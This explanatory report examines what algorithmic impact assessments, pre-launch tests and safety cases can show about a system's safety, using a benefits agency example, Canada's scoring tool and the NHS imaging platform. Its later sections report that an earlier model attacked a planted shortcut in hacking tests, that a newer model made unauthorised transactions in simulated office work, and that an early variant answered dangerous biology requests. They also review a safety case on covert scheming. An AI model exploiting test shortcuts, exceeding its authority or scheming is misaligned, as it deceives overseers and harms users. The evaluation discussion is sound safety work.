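# What algorithmic impact assessments can and cannot establish about a system's safety

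## What is an algorithmic impact assessment, and what is it for?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured study of a computer system's likely effects on people and society. The system usually makes decisions about people or helps officials and professionals make them. The study begins before the system goes into use, and most schemes call for updates afterwards. The assessor may be the developer that builds the system, the deployer that uses it on or for people, or an outside party. Researchers proposed AIAs mainly to make developers and deployers answer for what they build and use. Whether a completed assessment also shows that a system is safe depends a good deal on what the assessment was for.

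Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy software that reads incoming claims and sorts them into three queues: pay now, check by hand, or refer to the fraud team. An assessor would first ask who will deal with the software and which claimants it might treat differently from the rest. They would also ask how caseworkers might use it in unintended ways, either because they are poorly trained or because a manager finds a new use for the fraud queue. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, includes similar questions in *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), its guide for developers of medical AI. With small changes, these questions also apply to benefit claims.

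Teams following the guide also describe a best case and a worst case, and consider what could go wrong both when the system fails and when it works as intended. A faulty update, for example, could send a week's claims to the fraud team. Harm is harder to foresee when the system works as intended. The software might learn, correctly, that claims from people with several employers take longest to verify, and put them all in the slow queue. People with the least secure work would then wait longest for their money.

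The team then rates each harm for importance, urgency, difficulty and detectability, and plans a mitigation, a measure to make the harm less likely, less severe or easier to put right. For example, the agency might cap the number of days a claim can sit in the slow queue. Some claimants would still wait too long, and the risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk.

The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are measurable proxies for those harms. For example, falling behind on the rent while a claim is pending is a harm, and the average delay for each group of claimants is an impact. Assessors can record impacts, but the Institute accepts that they will not foresee every harm. It wants redress procedures ready for people who suffer the harms they miss.

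### Where the idea came from

Impact assessment predates its use on algorithms by about fifty years. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* traces the method's spread into privacy, data protection, human rights and police surveillance. Companies have used it for as long as governments have, because the law also covers private projects that need federal money or permits.

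In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, brought the method to public agencies' software. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that an agency do five things:

- assess its own existing and planned systems for unfairness, bias and other harms;
- give outside researchers a way to review the systems over time;
- tell the public what systems it has or wants, before it acquires them;
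- invite public comments and answer open questions;
- let people challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

Above all, they wanted the public and elected officials to be able to object before the agency signed a contract. They also saw that a rule covering only purchases would miss some systems. The data company Palantir, for example, had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Their proposal therefore covers every system before deployment, however the agency acquired it.

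Europe already had a similar tool, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk processing of personal data. Reisman and colleagues thought it too private for their purpose because organisations did not share DPIAs with the public and the process did not include review by outside researchers. They also noted that environmental impact statements had not solved environmental degradation, though observers credited the statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public. An AIA that had similar effects when agencies used benefits software would be worth having, but it would not establish whether any particular system was safe. Canada's federal government later adopted a questionnaire version of the AIA for its own departments.

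### What people want from an assessment

Four purposes recur in this literature, and they differ in how much they need anyone to pronounce on safety.

The earliest purpose in a project's life is to make developers work through a system's possible effects methodically while the design is still easy to change. Selbst, who writes about rules for private firms, names this as the first of two goals. An assessment can achieve it without reaching a verdict. For example, the supplier of the claims software might notice during the exercise that people who often move house will end up in the fraud queue, and fix the design. Selbst doubts that firms will do this well in the short term, because the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability shape how they carry out any such duty.

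Selbst's second goal is to record what the developer decided and why. The public knows that algorithms can do harm but cannot see which design choices lead to which problems, and the firms that could find out have too little reason to. A record would let outsiders hold a firm to account for its choices and help lawmakers write better rules later. Selbst argues that it can be useful even when firms comply imperfectly. It does need to be candid. A note that the developer knew of a risk and went ahead anyway could be the most valuable part of the record, but a team that expects to declare its system safe at the end has a reason to leave it out.

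A third purpose is to give affected people a say, which goes beyond safety. Reisman and colleagues wanted communities to help decide where automated systems are acceptable, or whether they are acceptable at all. A claimants' group might accept that the sorting software makes few mistakes and still object to using a machine to cast suspicion on people who ask for help.

Somebody has to judge the risk only when the assessment is used to decide whether to proceed. The decision-maker, who may be someone other than the assessor, makes that judgement and may compare the system's risks with those of the alternatives. For example, an agency might buy imperfect software because the present backlog leaves claimants worse off than the software would.

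The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote its guide for the proposed National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP) of England's National Health Service (NHS). The Institute has a longer list of goals for this assessment process: accountability, reflexivity (a team's examination of its own practices and motives), standardisation of the paperwork, independent scrutiny and transparency. It says it designed the process with patients' safety and care in mind, but none of the five goals is to establish that a product is safe.

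Of the purposes an assessment can serve, accountability comes closest to judging whether a system is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor who must explain its conduct and a forum that can question the actor, judge the answers and impose sanctions. The forum judges the developer's conduct and reasoning, which doesn't establish that the system is safe, because a careful developer's system can still go wrong and a careless developer's may never do so.

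### The process for the National Medical Imaging Platform

The NHS AI Lab, a national programme to bring AI into the health service, planned the National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP) as a collection of medical scans on which companies and academics could train and test their systems. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, a paper on the Lab's planning research, recommended that the platform also include ways to validate algorithms and deploy them in health care. Applicants would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before they could use the scans.

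Developers on the applicant's team first meet colleagues who make the important decisions, such as managers or lawyers, and spend two to three hours on the template. A notetaker needs another hour or two to write up the answers. The team then sends the completed template to the platform's Data Access Committee, which filters out applicants who do not meet its criteria.

Each remaining project then gets its own public workshop. The Lab pays a panel of eight to twelve people, chosen to reflect the range of people the system might affect, and gives them a two-hour induction. In the three-hour workshop, the developers explain their system in plain English for twenty minutes and take questions for another twenty. After that they mostly listen, while the panel spends 45 to 60 minutes working out who might benefit, who might be harmed if the system fails and what would reduce the risk. A "critical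 friend" who knows the field of technology and society helps the panel with its enquiries, and a rapporteur takes independent notes.

The team next revises its template based on what it heard, for which the Ada Lovelace Institute allows one to three hours. The panel reviews the changes. The committee then reads the new version and the rapporteur's report, and decides whether to release the scans based on the risks and whether the team has offered satisfactory mitigations. Its power to refuse enforces the whole process. If the application succeeds, the assessment is published. The team revisits the assessment after two years, or sooner if the product's function, scope or users change significantly.

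The Institute estimates that an applicant's team would spend between seven and eleven hours on the exercise, the workshop and the revision. This work produces informed opinion about how a system might affect people, some of it from patients whom developers seldom meet, but no measurements. Applicants complete the assessment before they get access to the scans, so those who want the scans for training may not yet have a working model to measure. The committee's approval allows a particular team to use the data for a particular project. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the finished product needs other evidence.

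The Institute states in its guide that the AIA does not replace a DPIA or the risk classification of medical devices by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. It considers that existing healthcare regulation covers quality and safety comprehensively, and directs the AIA at wider effects, such as whether a technology disadvantages some patients or invites misuse. A team could therefore complete the AIA well even if its scan-reading tool misses tumours.

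There appears to be no published result from the AIA trial, no count of the teams that took part, and no account of a design that changed or an application that the committee refused. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, still describes the AIA as "being trialled" for access to collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database, under a notice that the AI programme has ended. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* dates the AI Lab from 2019 to 2024 and puts its funding at £143.5 million. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* announces a favourable evaluation of the Lab as a whole.

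The NMIP process is carefully designed, but its ability to catch harms remains unproven. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself warned in 2022 that AIAs were largely untested in the public sector and not ready for general use.

### What an assessment is not

Several other kinds of evidence are closely related to an AIA, and people sometimes use the names loosely. Each would give the agency quite different information about the claims software.

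| Tool | What it is | What the benefits agency would get |
|---|---|---|
| AIA | A structured study, begun before use, of likely effects on people and society | A list of foreseeable harms, the people at risk and the planned mitigations |
| Test | A measurement of how the system behaves on chosen inputs | An error rate on, say, 10,000 past claims |
| Audit | An examination of an existing system or organisation against stated criteria | Findings on whether the live queues comply with, say, an equal-treatment rule |
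| Certificate | A formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a defined standard | Confirmation that the software met that standard when the body examined it |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting | A claim of safety whose steps the agency can check and dispute |

In practice, AIAs and safety cases can each use material from the other. A good AIA of the claims software would cite test results, and a safety case might use the AIA's list of harms to show that its argument had left out nothing obvious. But a safety case must claim that the system is good enough, while an AIA can be complete, honest and useful without making that claim.

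In this report, a system is "safe" if its risk is acceptable for a stated use. Requiring the absence of all harm would not be sensible, since it would rule out both the claims software and the clerks who sort claims today, who will also sometimes delay a valid claim.

The stated use matters as much as the risk. The same software may be acceptable for deciding which claim a caseworker opens first but unacceptable for stopping payments. Acceptability also depends on who is judging, since an agency that saves staff time may tolerate more risk than a claimant with no savings. A single error rate cannot resolve that difference, because a two per cent error rate can mean a day's delay when the software orders claims and a month without income when it stops payments.

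## What does the score or rating measure?

Canada requires its federal departments to score such stakes. Before a department starts using software that makes decisions about its clients, or helps officials make them, it must complete an AIA through an online questionnaire. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. The assessor is normally the department deploying the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments manage technology, maintains the questionnaire.

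### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (May 2026). The raw impact score is the sum of the points from the risk questions. Of the 169 possible points, 55 are for questions about data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision.

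If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise the raw score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example were a Canadian department and its claims software had a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the software at Level III. If the agency has 62 of the 77 possible mitigation points (80.5%), it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers the score to 76.5 (45%) and moves the software to Level II. With 61 points (79.2%), the agency gets no deduction and the software stays at Level III.

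Because of the threshold, an agency with 61 mitigation points gets the same result as one with none, and points beyond 62 don't reduce the score further. The deduction also changes the level only when the raw score is near the bottom of a band. A raw score of 110 would fall to 93.5, or 55%, and remain at Level III.

Because of the weights, the score also mixes the seriousness of a decision with the complexity of the project behind it. A system with the maximum score for both its impact and its type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%. It would need at least 25 more from the questions about the project, the technology and the data to get past Level II. A high-stakes system will often get those points anyway, because it uses sensitive personal data or a model that is hard to explain.

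### What the level changes

The table shows some of the safeguards that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set for each level as of 2024. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so details may have changed.

| Level | Score | Official definition | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact | None | Software may make it | None |
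| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact | At least one expert | Software may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | High impact | At least two experts | A human must make it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact | At least two experts | A human must make it | Treasury Board |

Departments could also meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

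Under those rules, the agency with 61 mitigation points would need a human to make the final decision on each claim and its most senior official to approve the system. With 62 points it would need neither. The software and the claimants would be the same in both cases, and the agency could earn the extra point by keeping an up-to-date log of changes to the model.

The level therefore roughly ranks a project's stakes and sets the minimum precautions. It is not an error rate or a probability of harm. A score of 53% does not mean that 53% of claimants will be harmed, or that the software is twice as dangerous as software that scores 26.5%.

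The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording for that year's revision. Departments rate how serious it could be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". No question covers how often these errors happen, so claims software that misfiles one claim in a hundred could get the same score as software that misfiles one in five.

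The revision also made the impact ratings depend less on likelihood. Departments used to rate what a decision's effects on people's rights, health or finances "will likely be", and now they rate what those effects "may be". This suits a tool for setting precautions, since rare but grave harms deserve attention, but a high rating is now weaker evidence that anyone will be harmed.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) suggested asking departments whether a system's effectiveness exceeded its potential impacts. That question came closer to a judgement about safety, but the spring 2025 wording does not include it.

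### Why required safeguards do not lower the level

The Secretariat states that putting the required measures in place does not change a project's level. The 15% deduction is compatible with this rule because it applies earlier, to measures that a department reports while filling in the questionnaire. The resulting level then determines which measures are required. If adopting those measures lowered the level, a department at Level III could appoint a human decision-maker, drop to Level II and then remove the human because Level II does not require one.

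Only a new AIA with updated information can change the level. But a new AIA can give credit for work that the old level made compulsory, so the separation is less strict than it looks. For example, the 2024 directive required projects at Level II and above to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. One mitigation question is about such an analysis of the data. An agency with 61 points could do the analysis, complete a new AIA and gain the points it needed for Level II.

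Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many mitigation questions concern plans ("Will you have documented processes in place…?"), so the first score can include credit for safeguards that do not exist yet. They complete it again before production to confirm that the answers match the system they built, and publish that second version.

### Reading a real assessment

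Employment and Social Development Canada runs Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers recalculate the benefit. Since 2013 they have faced about 300,000 recalculations a year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The department trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the "no change" cases and direct officers to the others.

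Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this workload tool gives a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a rating of Level I. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, so the current maximums do not apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page of May 2024, when that version was in use, gives maximums of 126 for the raw score and 46 for the mitigation score. The raw score was therefore 23.8% of its maximum, just inside Level I, and the mitigation score was 63% of its maximum, too low to qualify for the deduction.

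Questions about data contributed 18 of the 30 points. The tool got four points for using personal information, four for drawing on several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. The possible effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests contributed one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" for each.

The assessment contains a performance figure, but it received no points. In a text box about economic effects, the department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. It said that in the worst case, the model would mark a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more money.

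In an earlier assessment of a closely related model, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for classifying claim recalculations, Employment and Social Development Canada estimated that only around 10% of recalculations change the benefit. An office that closed every file unread would therefore be right about nine times in ten. The model may well do better than that, since the model's 90% could mean, for example, that it finds nine in ten of the claims that need no change. Even then, a reader would not know how many underpaid claimants it misses. The earlier assessment put the loss to such a claimant at $300 (median) or $900 (average), and the later one omits those amounts.

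As safeguards, the department planned to have staff check random samples of the "no change" claims by hand and to have officers recalculate a claim if the client asked about it. How much these checks help depends on the size of the samples and on whether underpaid people know to ask, but the assessment covers neither.

The two assessments also show how much can depend on one answer. The earlier model had a raw score of only 27 but was rated Level II under version 0.9.1 of the questionnaire. Totals from different versions are not directly comparable, but both versions included a question about whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The same official answered "Yes" on the first form, which added three points, and "No" on the second, which added none.

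If "Yes" was still worth three points in version 0.10.0, that answer would have raised the workload tool's score to 33 points, or 26%, and put it in Level II. The department would then have needed a peer review and a plain-language notice to clients, neither of which Level I required. Public scrutiny may have eased between the two assessments, but the form had no space to explain the answer, so an outsider cannot tell whether it did.

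Other answers are also reasons to check the file. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its low ratings for effects on rights and for effects on equality. It also reported that the tool would connect to other IT systems, then received a mitigation point for saying it would use the information in a closed system with no connections to any other system. There may be a technical explanation, but both answers count toward the score without one.

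### When the assessor does not know

When departments do not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option, which for a risk question is the one that adds the fewest points.

The claims software's raw score of 90 might include 8 points from two questions, each worth four points for "Yes" and nothing for "No". One might be whether the software connects to other IT systems. An agency that had not yet found out the answers from its supplier would answer "No" to both. The raw score would fall to 82, or 48.5%, and the software would drop from Level III to Level II, so the agency would need fewer safeguards because it knew less about the software.

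Not knowing an answer can lower the rating only on the risk questions. On mitigation questions, the same instruction works against the department. A department that does not know whether its software keeps an audit trail gets no points for having one, so it could miss the 80% threshold.

The rule is practical early in a project, when almost everything is unknown and assuming the worst throughout would push many modest systems into Level III or IV. The second assessment should also replace early guesses with facts, but some gaps will remain, especially when a supplier treats its model as a trade secret. Giving unknown answers the highest score in the second assessment would be safer, because departments would then have a reason to find the answers.

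Published results can also make a lack of information look like a favorable finding, because readers cannot tell whether "No" means that the department checked or that it could not find out. The 2025 revision partly fixes this. On a few questions, such as whether the training data represent the clients or contain biases that could lead to discrimination, departments can now answer "Unsure" and must explain why. Many other questions still offer only "Yes" or "No".

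### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

Even when every answer is accurate, the score may not measure harm well. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) looked at how impact assessment developed in other fields. They argue that impacts are proxies that institutions construct to evaluate harms and act on them, so somebody has to decide what an impact will count, who will measure it and who can demand a change because of it. They warn that organisations could settle on measures that are easy for them to understand but too far from the harms people suffer.

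The Employment Insurance assessment shows how much a score can differ from the harm a person experiences. In the department's worst case, somebody out of work does not get money they are owed, and perhaps borrows to pay the rent. The department recorded this on the form as "little to no impact" on economic interests, worth one point. That may be a fair description of the average effect over hundreds of thousands of files, but it is a poor description of the effect on a person who has lost $900.

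Metcalf, Moss and colleagues still want assessors to measure impacts, but with measures that are as close as possible to the actual harms and are built with help from affected communities and several kinds of experts. The department reported consulting its own legal, privacy and policy staff, among others, but no one outside the federal government, such as claimants, who might have chosen a different answer.

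The best defence of the Canadian scale is that it helps a government with many systems and few expert reviewers decide which projects get the most attention. A rough measure of harm is enough for that if it usually places software that can cut off someone's income above software that reorders a backlog. A uniform scale also stops each department from inventing a definition of high risk that suits it. In committee testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness cited the directive's four levels as a model for this reason and called "standard" the key word.

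This is a good argument for having a scale, but it also limits what anyone should infer from the result. Sorting can tolerate many small errors, but it fails if it regularly puts dangerous systems in Level I, where the 2024 directive required no peer review. The government could check for this by comparing the levels it assigned with later complaints, successful appeals and decisions that officials had to reverse.

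### Would another assessor reach the same level?

A uniform scale also needs assessors who apply it consistently. An early classroom study gives some reasons to doubt that they would, though it was not designed to measure agreement. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested three templates with 38 students in a university AI ethics course. One was version 0.10.0 of the Canadian questionnaire, the version behind the workload tool's rating. The others came from Microsoft and the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology officials.

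The students worked in teams of three or four during an 80-minute online class. Each played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that users could adapt to any purpose, and half assessed one built to conduct first-round job interviews. The students answered questions about their views before and after the exercise.

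Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The researchers ran no significance tests and treated the numbers as suggestive. The students had no real organisation to support them and little information about the product, so experienced officials might have done better.

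The template influenced what the students noticed, which is the study's most useful finding about agreement. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody using the other forms did. Several who used the US form worried about children, and only that form had a question about effects on under-18s. Users may therefore overlook a harm that their form omits.

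Several students also did not understand how their answers became points in the Canadian assessment or what the resulting score meant. One wanted to go back through the finished form to see which choices would have given a lower score. That would help a confused beginner, but it would also help a department just above a boundary find answers that would put it below. Another student pointed out that many mitigation questions asked only whether a procedure existed, and that the organisation could write the procedure itself with no minimum content. A department could therefore earn the same points for a perfunctory bias test as for a thorough one.

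Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms did not fit, and those using the Canadian form were especially likely to notice this. That form requires a specific decision, and the chatbot did not have one. A level therefore applies to one use of a system and does not carry over when another department uses the same model for a different decision.

The main text of the study gives no figure for how often teams with the same form and product reached the same result. The Secretariat could test agreement directly and cheaply by giving ten departments the complete file on one system, having each fill in the questionnaire separately and comparing the levels. If the levels differed widely, that would undermine the scale even for triage. Close agreement would make it more useful for sorting projects, but all ten departments could reach Level I without knowing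 how many underpaid claimants the software misses.

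## How far can evidence from before launch show that a system is safe?

To learn how many underpaid claimants a system misses, somebody has to run it on claims whose correct outcome they know and count the mistakes. That count is good evidence for some statements about safety and almost none for others, and an assessment usually includes both kinds. The same form can state that "the agency consulted its lawyers" and that "the software treats claimants fairly", but minutes of a meeting would be enough to confirm only the first.

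### What each claim needs

The table lists claims that an assessment of the benefits agency's software might make, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor followed a process | Dated records, minutes and signatures | The agency finished its AIA before it signed the contract |
| The assessor considered named harms | A written analysis of each harm | The agency and supplier discussed delays for people with several employers |
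| A specific hazard exists | One failure that other people can reproduce | The software sends valid claims with two payslips from the same week to the fraud queue |
| The failure rate is below a limit under stated conditions | A count of failures in enough independent, representative trials | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid claims go to the fraud queue |
| The system is safe in use | A failure rate, evidence about how people will use the system and what happens when it fails, and a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable | The agency can let the software order its claims |

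The AIAs described so far mostly contain evidence about process and the harms somebody considered. The 90% figure for the Employment Insurance model comes closest to a failure rate, but the assessment doesn't make clear what the figure measures.

An auditor needs process records to check whether the agency broke its own rules, but those records contain no measurements of the software.

### One failure against many successes

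If a tester finds a valid claim in the fraud queue and can reproduce the error, the hazard exists, even if the system sorts ten thousand other claims correctly. Those correct results would show only that the hazard is rare. Finding no valid claims in the fraud queue does not show that the hazard is absent, because the tester may have tried too few claims, or the wrong ones.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, recently tested a much larger system, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests, while versions with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. The failure therefore proved a weakness in one layer of protection, but not that the public product would have helped anyone.

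SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the set. This was a good result for outside testing, since SecureBio found a fault and OpenAI fixed it before launch. The refusals are weaker evidence than the earlier failure, because they cover only one set of requests and OpenAI had made the change in response to that set.

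Medical researchers have long had to interpret trials in which nobody fell ill. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The number of patients, or of claims, can be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### What a clean test can establish

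Suppose the agency runs the software on *n* past claims and finds no mistakes. Call the true failure rate *p*. The software gets any one claim right with probability 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

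(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

With 3,000 trials and no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%. An agency that makes a million decisions with the software could still make 1,000 wrong ones. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

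The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the error rate, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. An agency would make the same mistake if it quoted an upper limit of 0.1% as its expected error rate.

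The 95% means that software with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass a test of this size at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being under the limit. If twenty suppliers each offered software with a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, about one of them would have a perfect record to show the agency. A cautious buyer can ask for more confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a general formula that allows for this. At 99% confidence, the same 3,000 clean trials give a limit of about 0.15%.

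Averages can also hide a group that fares much worse than everyone else. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 test claims came from members of a small minority. The limit for that group is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. If the group also makes 1% of the agency's claims, a million decisions would include 10,000 about its members. About 950 of those could be wrong, which is nearly all of the 1,000 mistakes that the overall limit allows. The clean test is therefore compatible with software that makes no mistakes about the majority and gets almost one in ten decisions about the minority wrong.

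More trials on claims from the majority would do little to lower the limit for the minority. To set the same 0.1% limit for them, the agency would need about 3,000 clean trials on claims from the minority, and it may not have that many past claims. If not, an accurate assessment would include both limits.

### What breaks the limit

The formula is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle, that the system stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure.

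Test cases often differ from ordinary ones on purpose. A supplier might leave out illegible forms because they slow the test down, which makes the software look better than it is. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, often collect cases that earlier models got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model it released in September, repeatedly warns that error rates on such cases do not represent everyday use. Hard cases are good for finding faults and comparing versions, but nobody can use the results to calculate an error rate for the public without knowing how often such cases arise.

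OpenAI also reported a perfect score, for GPT-6 Astra. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-6 Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI wrote that this does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test covered two planted services in an unusual kind of task.

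In simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time, even with instructions about when to ask the user for approval. It took no destructive actions, but the rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%, so a zero rate for one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about another. The tasks were deliberately tricky, so these percentages are not real-world rates.

Correlated failures reduce how much a test can show. Suppose the agency's 3,000 test claims come from 100 employers, 30 from each, and the software either reads all of an employer's payslips correctly or misreads them all. After the first payslip from an employer, the other 29 add no information. The agency in effect has only 100 trials, so the limit on the error rate is about 3%, or 30,000 wrong decisions in a million. It could have learned much more by testing one claim from each of 3,000 employers.

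Reusing a test also weakens it. If the supplier corrects the software after each mistake and runs the same claims again, the software will eventually pass, but it may have improved only on those claims. The agency needs to test it on claims the supplier has not seen. For the same reason, OpenAI says which of its tests it built after GPT-6 Astra had finished training.

After launch, the supplier may update the model, a manager may lower the threshold for the fraud queue, or a new benefit may bring in people whose paperwork looks different. Strictly, the agency must then start its count of clean trials again. Repeating the old test may catch something the update broke, but it cannot cover new kinds of claims. *Missing data as data* argues that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample includes nearly the whole population. The agency could test the software on nearly all of last year's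 claims, but that sample would include none of next year's.

The formula also counts only the failures that testers recognise. If they notice half of the wrong decisions, the real limit after 3,000 trials with no recognised failures doubles to 0.2%. Worse, the agency will probably take its "correct" answers from caseworkers' past decisions. If caseworkers wrongly suspected people who often move house, software that copied those decisions would get a perfect score.

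Some harms would not appear in pre-launch tests at all. A test of sorting accuracy does not measure how long people wait in the slow queue, or whether a caseworker treats someone more harshly after seeing a fraud flag. An assessor can add tests for harms like these, but only once somebody has thought of them.

### How a safety case uses the evidence

Even with a sound limit on the failure rate, the agency still has a decision to make. A safety case connects that limit to the decision by tying each piece of evidence to an explicit claim.

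The agency might claim that, for the next twelve months, ordering claims with this software will make fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid claimants wait more than an extra week. It would need to support three things:

- The software sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid claims to the fraud queue. The evidence is the clean test, provided its assumptions hold.
- Nobody in the other queues waits more than an extra week. The evidence is a cap on waiting times and records showing that the agency has enough staff to keep to it.
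- The software stays as tested. The evidence is a contract that forbids updates until the agency has repeated the test on new claims.

If half the staff go on holiday in August and the agency can't keep to the cap, it knows which part of its argument has failed. A test report alone would not reveal this, because its results would be the same as in spring.

This claim holds only under stated constraints. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes such claims from direct assertions of safety and from claims based on a system's capabilities. The agency could also make a capability claim, for example that the software cannot stop a payment because it has no access to the payment system. An engineer could verify that in an afternoon, which would rule out one of the worst outcomes without estimating a rate.

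Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a far more ambitious safety case, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini was not capable enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the argument step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

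The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They judged that the same tests only weakly supported the claim that mattered for deployment, that the model lacked the abilities it would need to do harm in practice. They expressed these judgements in words rather than as probabilities because probabilities would have been too subjective and the test items overlapped.

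They also found a weak assumption that more testing would not have fixed. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm. But in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent stray orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model would succeed, but they do show that one change in the wrong place can get past ordinary controls without any stealth.

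Several other objections apply to safety cases in general:

- **Bias.** A developer that writes its own case tends to look for evidence that supports it. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter this by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.
- **Vague terms.** DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition. Nor did it say whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
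- **No expiry date.** DeepMind gave no period of validity, although developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.
- **Open doubts.** DeepMind listed weaknesses in its own argument but did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.
- **Too much weight on the product.** Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about how an organisation builds and manages its systems. The reviewers do not think that tests of a model whose workings nobody can inspect are enough when the stakes are high.

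The last objection makes process records more important than they were at the top of the table. They cannot establish a failure rate, but a safety case may depend on them. The agency's rule about updates adds little to that case unless someone can show that staff follow it.

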